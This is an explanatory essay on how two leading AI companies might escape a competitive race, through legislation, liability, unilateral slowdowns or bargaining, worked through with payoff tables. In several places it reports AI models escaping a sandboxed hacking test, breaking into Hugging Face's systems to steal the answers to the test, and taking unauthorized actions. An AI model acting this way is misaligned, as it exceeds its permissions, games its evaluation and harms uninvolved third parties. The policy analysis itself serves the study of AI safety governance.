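# Legislation or bargaining as a way out of a two-company AI race

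## Two companies in a race, and the possible ways out

An AI race is a contest in which each developer moves faster, or spends less on safety, than it would if its rival did not exist. The leading case in 2026 is the rivalry between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both are American companies whose leaders have warned that AI could do grave harm, and both accept that developers may have to slow down. Such a slowdown is called "pacing the frontier". The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time and the firms that build them. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and institutions can keep up, and it need not mean stopping.

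People disagree about what would get two rivals to do this. Some look to a law that binds both. Others think the outcome depends on what the firms can get from each other by bargaining, or on how customers and courts already penalize a firm that moves recklessly.

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into another company, Hugging Face. A week later more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. In September *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and then among governments. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and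 Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, played down the danger, according to 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, told the companies to slow down if they wished and to ask for nothing in return.

### Why firms that would rather slow down still race

Suppose two firms, A and B, each choose between slowing and racing. The numbers below are invented and represent how much each firm values each outcome, with A's number first.

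| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 10, 10 | 1, 13 |
| **A races** | 13, 1 | 4, 4 |

Each company gets 10 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 13, because it takes the customers, the investors and the researchers, and the other gets 1. A is therefore better off by 3 if it races, whether B slows down (13 instead of 10) or races (4 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 4 each, when they could have had 10.

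Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is a small instance of a collective action problem, in which each party does best for itself by not contributing to something that would leave all of them better off. This can happen even when nobody is reckless or confused. Talking doesn't help much on its own, because even if A fully believes B's promise to slow, racing still scores 3 more for A, as the left-hand column shows. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the label to the AI companies. It also mentioned that Anthropic had disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, which may make the companies' version worse than the textbook one. If AI systems come to do the work of building more capable AI systems, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement, the firm with the better model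 will also be better equipped to make the next one. A small lead could then grow, and so could the gap between the payoffs of 13 and 1.

The best evidence on whether the firms rank the outcomes this way is the employees' statement, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacks the tools for pacing the whole frontier at once. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed it. Mowshowitz quoted a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, about 10% of its staff, and 350 from OpenAI, about 3%. But the signatories asked for preparations, and endorsing these did not require a company to slow down or give anything up, so a firm that meant to race whatever happened could have endorsed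 the statement too. The statement is good evidence that many insiders think they are stuck, but weaker evidence of what their employers would do if someone offered them the outcome in the top-left corner of the table.

A small change in the payoffs produces a different game. The lone racer might get 8 instead of 13, perhaps because customers distrust a firm that has dropped its precautions, or because that firm's own systems are the most likely to fail. If B slows, A now prefers to slow as well, 10 against 8. If B races, A still prefers to race, 4 against 1. Each firm would slow if it were sure that the other would. Theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

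Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B slowing. On average, slowing is worth 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so slowing is better for A only if *p* is above 0.6. In the original table, racing is worth exactly 3 more than slowing at every value of *p*.

So the two games call for different remedies. In a stag hunt, the firms may lack only good information. Amodei's embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with employee-like access inside an AI company, could supply it by confirming to each firm that the other had slowed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same evaluators would only let A watch B slow down and then race past it, unless something else deterred A from racing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic had committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for OpenAI. This is unilateral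 restraint, a precaution that a firm takes without any promise from its rival. It does not settle which game the companies are in, because admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than falling behind.

### The harm that neither firm counts

All the numbers so far are the firms' own, but people outside the two companies also have a stake, as the July incident shows. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to steal the answers to the test. The incident set OpenAI back, because it took an unreleased model out of use and accepted slower research while it repaired its controls. It also disrupted Hugging Face, which had agreed to none of this. Hugging Face's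 *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff had to detect the intrusion, contain it and work out whether the attack had touched customers' data.

Economists call a cost of this kind an externality. Amodei concedes that the damage here was small, but worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of AI agents, no better behaved, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Some insiders fear far worse. Nolan quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. A company can lose at most what it is worth, so when the harm is much larger than that, nearly all of it falls on other people. A firm that weighs only its own losses will therefore take too much risk even if it has no rival.

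This limits what any bargain between the two firms can achieve. If a middling pace were worth 11 to each firm and did 5 of expected harm to everyone else, the firms would agree on it over the slower pace, because together they would get 22 instead of 20. But with the harm to everyone else included, the middling pace yields 17 and the slower pace yields 20. A deal removes the harm the firms do to each other but may not reduce the harm to everyone else. It can also add new harms, since customers may pay more when competitors agree to hold back, and patients may wait longer for the medical advances that Amodei expects from AI.

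### How far ahead the two companies are

The table has two players and the industry has more. Sacks nonetheless calls it a duopoly, a market that two sellers dominate, and cites market share, revenue growth and model capability, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, a Chinese summary of an interview. The research firm SemiAnalysis used the same word in July. Its reason, as 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026) reported from Taiwan, was that the two companies were adding new recurring revenue at about the same monthly rate, while Google had slipped to fifth place. At the end of November Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison, judged the two neck and neck:

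| Late November 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Best public model, Epoch Capabilities Index | about 174 | about 174 |
| Annualized revenue | $81 billion | heading for about $70 billion |
| Commitments to buy computing power | about $895 billion | about $750 billion |
| Value of the company | about $1.2 trillion (stock market) | $1.25 trillion (last private funding round) |

The research group Epoch AI compiles the index in the first row, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Hong (2026) confirms in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that one model from each company tops the index.

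Google is the closest competitor to the two leading companies. In October its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and closer to the top than any Google model since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, considered a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, an impressive improvement but still overrated. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, puts Google in OpenAI's place as one of the two leaders. By Pejic's figures, OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter against Anthropic's $17 billion, and its operating losses were 24 times Anthropic's, whereas Google owns its chips, cloud, models and channels to customers. Pejic and SemiAnalysis disagree partly because SemiAnalysis looked at current sales, while Pejic considers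 who can afford to keep going.

Meta and SpaceXAI have enough computing power to matter; Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts both among the five largest frontier developers. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, its first model at the frontier, though Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, points out that the company has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell it through. In July PitchBook (2026) considered SpaceXAI's Grok models good value on paper but commercially the weakest of the group, in a business losing more than $6 billion a year. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another source of competition. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) observed in August that competition for users already extended beyond the "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly".

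So "duopoly" fairly describes who leads on capability and sales, but other companies could lead next year. In the payoff table, the 10 that each firm gets from a shared slowdown depends on nobody else catching up during it. If Google or Meta would do so, the 10 shrinks, and if it shrinks below 4, the two leaders no longer want to slow down even together.

### Bargains, binding rules and the government above the firms

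One way out of the race is a self-enforcing agreement, which each company keeps, even without a court or regulator, because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Such an agreement is possible because the companies face the same choice with every new model. Suppose that A breaks an agreement to slow down and B races from then on. A gains 3 in the first round (13 instead of 10) and loses 6 in every later one (4 instead of 10). If a company values each round at least a third as much as the one before, it has nothing to gain overall by breaking the agreement. The agreement works only if B can still retaliate in later rounds and notices the breach. Recursive self-improvement threatens the first condition, since a company that pulls far enough ahead in one round may have nothing to fear from its rival in the next.

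The terms of an agreement depend on each firm's bargaining power, its ability to obtain good terms. That power grows as the firm's no-deal outcome, what it gets if negotiation fails and the race goes on, improves relative to its rival's. In the table, the no-deal outcome is 4 for each firm. A shared slowdown is worth 20 in all, so a deal creates a gain of 12, and if the firms split that gain evenly, each ends up with 10. If A were stronger, so that an unrestrained race would give it 7 and B only 1, a deal would still create 12, but an even split of the gain would leave A with 13 and B with 7. B's smaller share might take the form of a lower ceiling on computing power or a longer wait between releases. The leader and the follower will therefore seldom agree on what a fair slowdown looks like. Karpf remarks that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to pace it. A slowdown that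 preserved every firm's position would have kept Anthropic in the lead.

A binding rule is a legal duty that applies whether or not a firm consents, with a penalty for violations. If racing costs a firm more than 3 in fines or lost licenses, slowing becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does, so neither has to trust the other. The penalty must be larger if the authorities may miss a violation. If they have a one-in-four chance of detecting it, the penalty must exceed 12.

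Only somebody with authority over both firms can impose such a rule. Anthropic and OpenAI are both subject to a government, which has already used that authority. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and how OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Countries have no such authority above them. The United States and China could sign a treaty, but no court could make either keep it, so their agreement would have to be self-enforcing. Arguments about arms races between countries therefore apply only partly to a race between companies in one country.

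If a government can impose what two domestic firms might fail to agree on, their bargaining may not matter. Amodei has since set out principles for such legislation. Yet in a September appeal published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves at once. The companies may also bargain while a law is being written. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two rivals had allied in Washington over the risks of open-weight models, which compete with both. If firms shape a rule to serve themselves rather than the public, the result is regulatory capture, and capture by two firms is a kind of deal between them. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks rejects the premise of both approaches,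 holding that product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies. If he is right, the 13 in the table is too high.

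## The view that each firm can slow down on its own

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, argued that nothing is stopping Anthropic and OpenAI from slowing down. He wrote in September that the two companies are the frontier, so if they fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, they can agree not to build it. Constantin reported that he accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". In an interview on September 14, he said that making safe products is a basic duty, which a company should not trade for an exemption from antitrust law or from liability. According to 凤凰网科技, he felt as though the companies were haggling with the government.

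Much of this is hard to dispute. No law requires a company to start training its next model this month. Reliable products also sell better than ones that break into other companies' systems, and a bank choosing an AI supplier has good reason to ask about the July incident. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman accepted that a shift toward safety would have downsides, but thought maintaining confidence that American companies are developing AI responsibly was worth them. If OpenAI values that confidence so highly, it has a reason to slow down whatever Anthropic or Congress does.

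Sacks does not oppose all oversight. He told Bloomberg that transparency and auditing standards were a good idea, as long as the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. He objects to requiring officials to approve models first, which he compared to the American offices that issue driver's licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks would rely instead on customers and on product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay when defective products injure people. On liability he agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who had written that AI companies could face civil or even criminal cases over unsafe models.

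### How liability makes a firm count the harm

In the payoff table, racing is worth 3 more to each firm than slowing, whatever the other firm does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that racing also adds a 5% chance of an accident that does 100 of harm to outsiders, or 5 on average. If the victims can sue and recover everything they lost, the firm expects to pay 5 in damages to gain 3, so it slows down whatever its rival does, just as it would under a large enough fine. It also slows before anyone is hurt, provided its managers, insurers or shareholders work this out in time.

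This has an advantage over an approval system because no official has to work out what pace is safe. The firm knows its own models best, and it pays if it is wrong. Josh Marshall, who is no admirer of Sacks, agrees in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* that liability is a key issue. He sees the history of the big technology companies as largely one of externalities that nobody properly accounted for.

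The sum comes out differently when the firm cannot pay, or when nobody can prove that it should. Suppose the firm can pay at most 100:

| Accident that racing makes more likely | Added chance | Harm to others | Average harm | Average payment | Does the firm slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, always traced to the firm | 5% | 100 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Catastrophic, always traced to the firm | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 | No |
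| Moderate, traced half the time | 5% | 100 | 5 | 2.5 | No |

Racing does the same average harm to outsiders in every row, but liability deters it only in the first row. The catastrophic accident is ten times as harmful and a tenth as likely, but the firm goes bankrupt long before it has paid for the damage.

Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. The hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that Amodei fears would far exceed that sum. The company's stock market value is much larger, but victims couldn't collect it, and it would collapse on news of such an accident. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Sacks accepts this gap because he doubts that the danger is so great. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers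 to ensure their tech is safe*. His case for relying on liability depends heavily on that judgment. Legislators could narrow the gap by making developers carry insurance, but that would take a new law.

Victims may have trouble tracing the harm to a company. OpenAI disclosed that its own model was the intruder at Hugging Face, but victims can't count on companies to do that. Product liability law also fits the July incident badly, because it mostly covers what a company sells or distributes, and OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. A victim of this kind of harm would usually have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Courts often look at what other firms in the industry do when deciding what care is reasonable. If both leading companies are racing, a court may find it hard to call either one's pace negligent.

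Constantin notes that from December 9, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim won't have to show that the maker was careless. The victim will still generally have to show that a defect caused the harm.

Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation to it. He argues that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's argument answers one of Sacks's complaints, that the companies wanted an approval process to replace product liability. Amodei and Sacks still disagree about whether liability is enough.

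### The Race to the Top

Liability makes recklessness more expensive. A firm may also gain by being careful, and Amodei has built much of Anthropic's strategy on this idea, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how it works in hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

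These rewards could end the race on their own only if they were worth more than the 3 that a firm gains by racing. But they can also combine with liability, so the case for voluntary slowing doesn't require either to be enough alone. In the last row of the table, the firm expected to pay 2.5 in damages and raced anyway. If it also expected to lose 1 in recruits and customers by racing, its expected losses would total 3.5 and it would slow down.

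The best recent example is embedded evaluators. When Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September, Altman called this a great idea and wrote "we will do the same", in a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Evaluators do little to set a company back in the race, though. A researcher may admire a firm's precautions and still want to work on the most capable models, which are also what many customers pay for. Amodei's account of hiring refers only to "some responsible or positive practice X", so a reader can't tell whether rivals have copied any practice that delayed them by months.

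The evidence about customers also doesn't show that they would stay with a firm that slowed down. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company refused demands from the Pentagon, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which summarizes reporting by Axios. Those customers were rewarding a political stand that didn't delay or weaken the product. Anthropic had meanwhile loosened its promise to delay risky AI, arguing that its rivals would not wait.

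Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want Anthropic to hire them, which would mislead other companies about its importance. His larger objection is that Anthropic is running the Race to the Top and the dangerous race to develop AI at the same time. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. That acceleration may be justified if Anthropic's precautions are good enough. Mowshowitz considers them "woefully inadequate", in which case Anthropic is speeding up the dangerous race in order to spread precautions that aren't good enough.

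Not everyone who favored voluntary precautions expected them to make law unnecessary. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hope that practices many developers had adopted would become the minimum required by regulation. If political will proved weak, the voluntary practices might be the best available.

### What Anthropic did in November 2026

Anthropic then slowed down without a promise from OpenAI, a bigger sacrifice than admitting evaluators. It delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior fits human intentions, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For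 Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The company also began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on the capabilities of later ones. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up.

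This is good evidence for Sacks's basic claim. A leading company slowed down without a law or a deal, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when new shareholders might have objected. How much it slowed is less clear. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, thinks the effect on capabilities was small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave the group's estimate as a median delay of 2 to 3 days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

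The estimate comes from the group's model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over AI research. The forecasters use it to project how much later a milestone would arrive under a given measure, and they report the median of a wide range of results. The estimated delay is a few days rather than six weeks mainly because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Its staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods, so the run that starts in January may be better than one started in November would have been. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

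A waiting period has more effect because it applies again with each new model and holds back the AI that would otherwise speed up the research. Lifland expects that the 14-day wait, if it applied throughout the takeoff (the period in which AI takes over AI research), would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which by the same modeling would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

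Anthropic has adopted a wait less than a quarter as long as the minimum its chief executive thinks a law should require of everyone. Caution about an untried method may explain part of the difference. But a wait this short is also what one would expect from a firm that is willing to slow down and afraid to do so alone.

The training delay could still have been useful. Anthropic wanted six weeks to secure the weights and improve alignment, and if Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days is right, it got them while losing very little progress in capabilities. But that makes the delay a weak test of Sacks's view, because a company willing to take a precaution that barely slows it down may not take one that sets it back a lot. Outsiders also can't easily tell how real the delay is. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining and would have turned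 to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause, announced so publicly, would probably lead someone to blow the whistle.

### What OpenAI matched

OpenAI had already matched the promise on evaluators. It had also slowed its own training more than once, but only after something went wrong. In August it described a two-week training pause that followed the break-in at Hugging Face. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Similarly, Anthropic's earlier slowdown came after Claude took unauthorized actions in tests. The company paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

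Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay later the same day as Amodei's. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Lotz, describing the essay, mentions no new training delay, waiting period or pause in releases at OpenAI. Altman and Brockman instead proposed that all the leading companies accept limits on how far AI may surpass people. Each company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed the next threshold. One measure of progress would be perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

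The Race to the Top would predict that OpenAI copies Anthropic's delay or its 14-day wait. OpenAI had not announced either by the end of November, but one day is far too short to test the prediction, and the September pause had already delayed OpenAI. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, guessed that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic now planned to slow. If so, waiting may have done little to weaken Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI.

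### Who leads after a lone slowdown

The usual reply to Sacks is that a firm which slows down alone mainly changes who is in the lead. AI development continues, and the new leader may be less careful. Dearnaley gives an example in which Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. By that estimate, stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 60%.

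A short delay is different from stopping. Suppose slowing down would raise the chance of a good outcome if Anthropic leads from 80% to 90%, but a rival would take the lead with probability *q*, and the chance of a good outcome would then be 60%. The overall chance is 0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.6*q*, which is above 0.8 only if *q* is less than one third. On these figures, Anthropic should accept a six-week delay that carries little risk of losing the lead, and refuse a delay long enough to make losing it likely.

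Anthropic's safety policy follows a similar logic. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which the company has a two-month lead and a dangerous model. According to the post, the policy would require Anthropic to delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it had used up its lead. By late November, Anthropic had almost no lead, at least on public models.

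This reasoning is easy to abuse. OpenAI can reason the same way about Anthropic, and then both companies race, each believing the world is safer if it leads, though at most one of them can be right. A company may also overstate the threat from competitors behind it. In *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, another LessWrong discussion, one participant doubted that Musk's company was close to the frontier, since it was selling much of its computing power to Anthropic.

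But OpenAI is close enough to limit what Anthropic can do alone. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind. Even Sacks advised the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence, which would require a deal between them.

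## The view that the two firms should strike a deal

People who favor a deal think the companies can achieve more by negotiating with each other than either can by slowing down alone, and that they can reach an agreement well before Congress passes a law.

Companies can reach a private agreement faster than any legislature can act. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Altman matched Anthropic's commitment on evaluators within a day of Amodei's essay and said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks. In June, Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, saw no sign that Congress was about to make developers stop at a given level of capability. But OpenAI gave up little by matching the commitment, and companies would take longer to settle terms that delayed their progress by months.

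The companies also know more than any legislator about what they are building. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, warn that regulators who can't tell how risky a system is may be too strict or too lenient. Developers don't fully understand their models either, but they know how a training run is going, what the next model can already do, and which precautions hardly slow the work, so they could agree on those precautions first. They could also change the terms quickly. If the two firms capped the computing power for a training run and somebody then found a way to train an equally capable model with half as much, the firms could lower the cap within days, whereas Congress would have to amend a statute.

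### Coase and the conditions for a bargain

The general argument that people can bargain their way out of harming each other comes from the economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which considers a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighboring farm and eat the crops. Suppose one more steer would earn the rancher $50 and destroy $80 worth of crops. If the rancher must pay for the damage, the steer isn't worth keeping. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer can offer the rancher $65 to do without the steer, which leaves both of them better off. The neighbors avoid the waste under either law, though the law determines who pays.

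Anthropic and OpenAI are like two ranchers whose herds trample each other's fields. The law lets both firms race, so each must offer the other something in return for holding back, and the natural offer is to hold back too. In the original payoff table this is a fair trade, since it raises each firm's payoff from 4 to 10.

The argument works only if the parties know who has the right to do what and how much is at stake, negotiation is cheap, and someone can enforce the deal. Everyone who suffers the harm must also take part. Coase knew that these conditions often fail, and much of the article is about what the law should do when bargaining is too expensive.

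Two companies with a few decision-makers each can negotiate easily, but they do worse on the other conditions for successful bargaining. Neither can see exactly what the other is training, and a court might refuse to enforce their agreement because of antitrust law. The public bears most of the risk of a catastrophe but takes no part in the negotiations, so the firms might settle on a pace that is too fast for everyone else.

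### Splitting the gain when one firm is ahead

The firms also have to agree on how to divide the gain from a deal. When neither firm is ahead, splitting the gain equally leaves each with 10 of the 20 that a shared slowdown is worth. The slowdown already produces that division, so neither firm has to pay the other.

Now suppose that one firm has a lead, and that an unrestrained race would be worth 11 to the leader and 1 to the follower. Slowing down would still be worth 10 to each firm, so it raises the total from 12 to 20, a gain of only 8. Splitting that gain equally adds 4 to each firm's payoff from the race, leaving the leader with 15 and the follower with 5. To reach that split, the follower must pay the leader 5.

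If the follower can't pay, the leader refuses, because racing is worth 11 to it and a slowdown only 10. The race continues, even though a slowdown would be worth 8 more to the two firms together. Askell and colleagues describe this case in a footnote, where cooperation creates more value overall but leaves one side worse off. They say cooperation becomes more likely if the parties can redistribute the gains.

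Any payment between 1 and 9, not just 5, would leave both firms better off than in the race. At 1 the leader would do only as well as in the race, and at 9 the same would be true of the follower. An equal split is a common prediction for two bargainers with similar patience and skill, and it always sets the payment at half the difference between their no-deal outcomes.

Danger can take the place of a payment. Suppose both firms believe that racing carries a 50% chance of a disaster that would leave them with nothing, and that slowing down together would avoid it. Their no-deal outcomes fall by half:

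| What the race is worth (leader, follower) | Gain from a deal | After an equal split | Follower pays | Would the leader slow down unpaid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 (no leader) | 12 | 10, 10 | 0 | Yes |
| 11, 1 | 8 | 15, 5 | 5 | No |
| 5.5, 0.5 (the same lead, with a 50% risk of disaster) | 14 | 12.5, 7.5 | 2.5 | Yes |

In the last row the leader would still like a payment, but it would rather slow down for nothing than race. A risk far below 50% is enough for this, since the leader's 11 falls below 10 once the chance of disaster exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. The heads of both firms have warned of grave harm, and if they mean it, a deal may be possible without any payment. But the calculation depends on how risky the leader believes its own race is, and a leader that trusts its own precautions will put the risk lower and hold out for more.

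### Why the follower cannot easily pay

Cash is the obvious way to pay, but the sums would be large. In the example, the follower gives up half of what the slowdown is worth to it. For a company valued at more than a trillion dollars, a comparable payment would be hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI is already losing money.

The firms would first have to agree on which of them is ahead. Their best public models are about equal, and the best evidence about the next ones is secret. Each firm has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do in a race, because every extra point it claims for its no-deal outcome adds half a point to its share of the deal. If each insists that the race is worth 11 to it, together they are asking for at least 22, but a slowdown produces only 20.

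Compensating the leader with computing power would avoid the need for cash, but the leader could later use it to train larger models, which would undo part of the slowdown. Sharing models or research is more useful when the follower is the one that needs persuading. But a second copy of a model's weights gives thieves another place to steal them from, and Askell and colleagues point out that research results and code can be hard to separate from a company's product plans.

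Equity looks more promising in theory. Suppose each firm in the original table receives a share *s* of whatever the other gets. If A races while B slows, A receives 13(1 − *s*) + 1*s*, or 13 − 12*s*, which is less than the 10 it would get by slowing if *s* is above one quarter. If A slows while B races, A receives 1 + 12*s*, which is more than the 4 it would get by racing if *s* is above the same threshold. So if each firm were entitled to more than a quarter of the other's payoff, both would prefer to slow down whatever the other did. Unequal stakes could also serve as the follower's payment to the leader.

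But a quarter of either company is worth about $300 billion, and a leader that expects to decisively beat its rival may not want the rival's shares. Companies that own so much of each other also have less reason to compete on price. Competition authorities would probably treat the swap much like a merger.

Under the Windfall Clause, a milder way of sharing the prize, each developer promises to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an existing model of an AI race, in which a developer that takes fewer precautions moves faster and a disaster leaves every developer with nothing. In this model, the winner takes fewer precautions the closer its rival is and the more it minds losing. For example, a winner with a lead of 0.2 that regards a rival's victory as 80%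 as bad as a disaster chooses a safety level of 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8), which means a 75% chance of disaster.

If, for example, both firms pledge half of the prize to causes they value 80% as much as keeping the money, losing matters less to them. The safety level rises to 0.45, and the chance of disaster falls to 55%. A pledge of about 79% would remove the risk. The firms can benefit too, because a smaller share of a safe prize may be worth more than all of one that probably ends in disaster. Bova and colleagues also found that firms have more reason to join a deal when the race is more dangerous.

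The result depends on the firms caring about the causes. By the same formula, a pledge to causes they consider worthless has no effect on safety, because it reduces the winner's reason to avoid a disaster as much as its reason to win. Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives up anything alone. They also acknowledge the harder problem that a winner with such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt the courts and keep the money.

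### What makes cooperation likelier

A deal that both firms want to sign may still tempt either of them to break it. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation likelier, and each corresponds to a number in the original example:

| Factor | Number | Cooperation is likelier if it is | One way to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that the other firm will slow | *p* | higher | Reports from evaluators |
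| Value of slowing together | 10 | higher | Joint safety research |
| Value of slowing alone | 1 | higher | Slowing in small steps |
| Value of racing alone | 13 | lower | Fines or liability |
| Value of racing together | 4 | lower | Evidence that the race is dangerous |

The factors work best in combination. Trust alone is useless in the original table, but it matters in the stag hunt, where a firm slows only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do so. The firm needs less trust if it has less to lose when its rival doesn't slow. If slowing alone were worth 3 in the stag hunt instead of 1, any probability above one third would be enough.

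Askell and colleagues therefore favor increasing openness gradually, so that neither side risks much at any stage. Trust can grow this way because a company that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it in return, but distrust spreads in the same way. Anthropic's six-week training delay could be a first step of this kind. Anthropic gives up little by delaying, which is an advantage in a first step, but OpenAI learns little about whether Anthropic would keep to terms that required a large sacrifice.

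Because Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly tied, they may find a deal unusually easy to agree on but also be unusually tempted to break it. In the bargaining example, firms with equal prospects have no payment to argue about. But Askell and colleagues expect closely matched leaders to cooperate less, because a small burst of speed can put either in front.

### Promises and plans to slow down together

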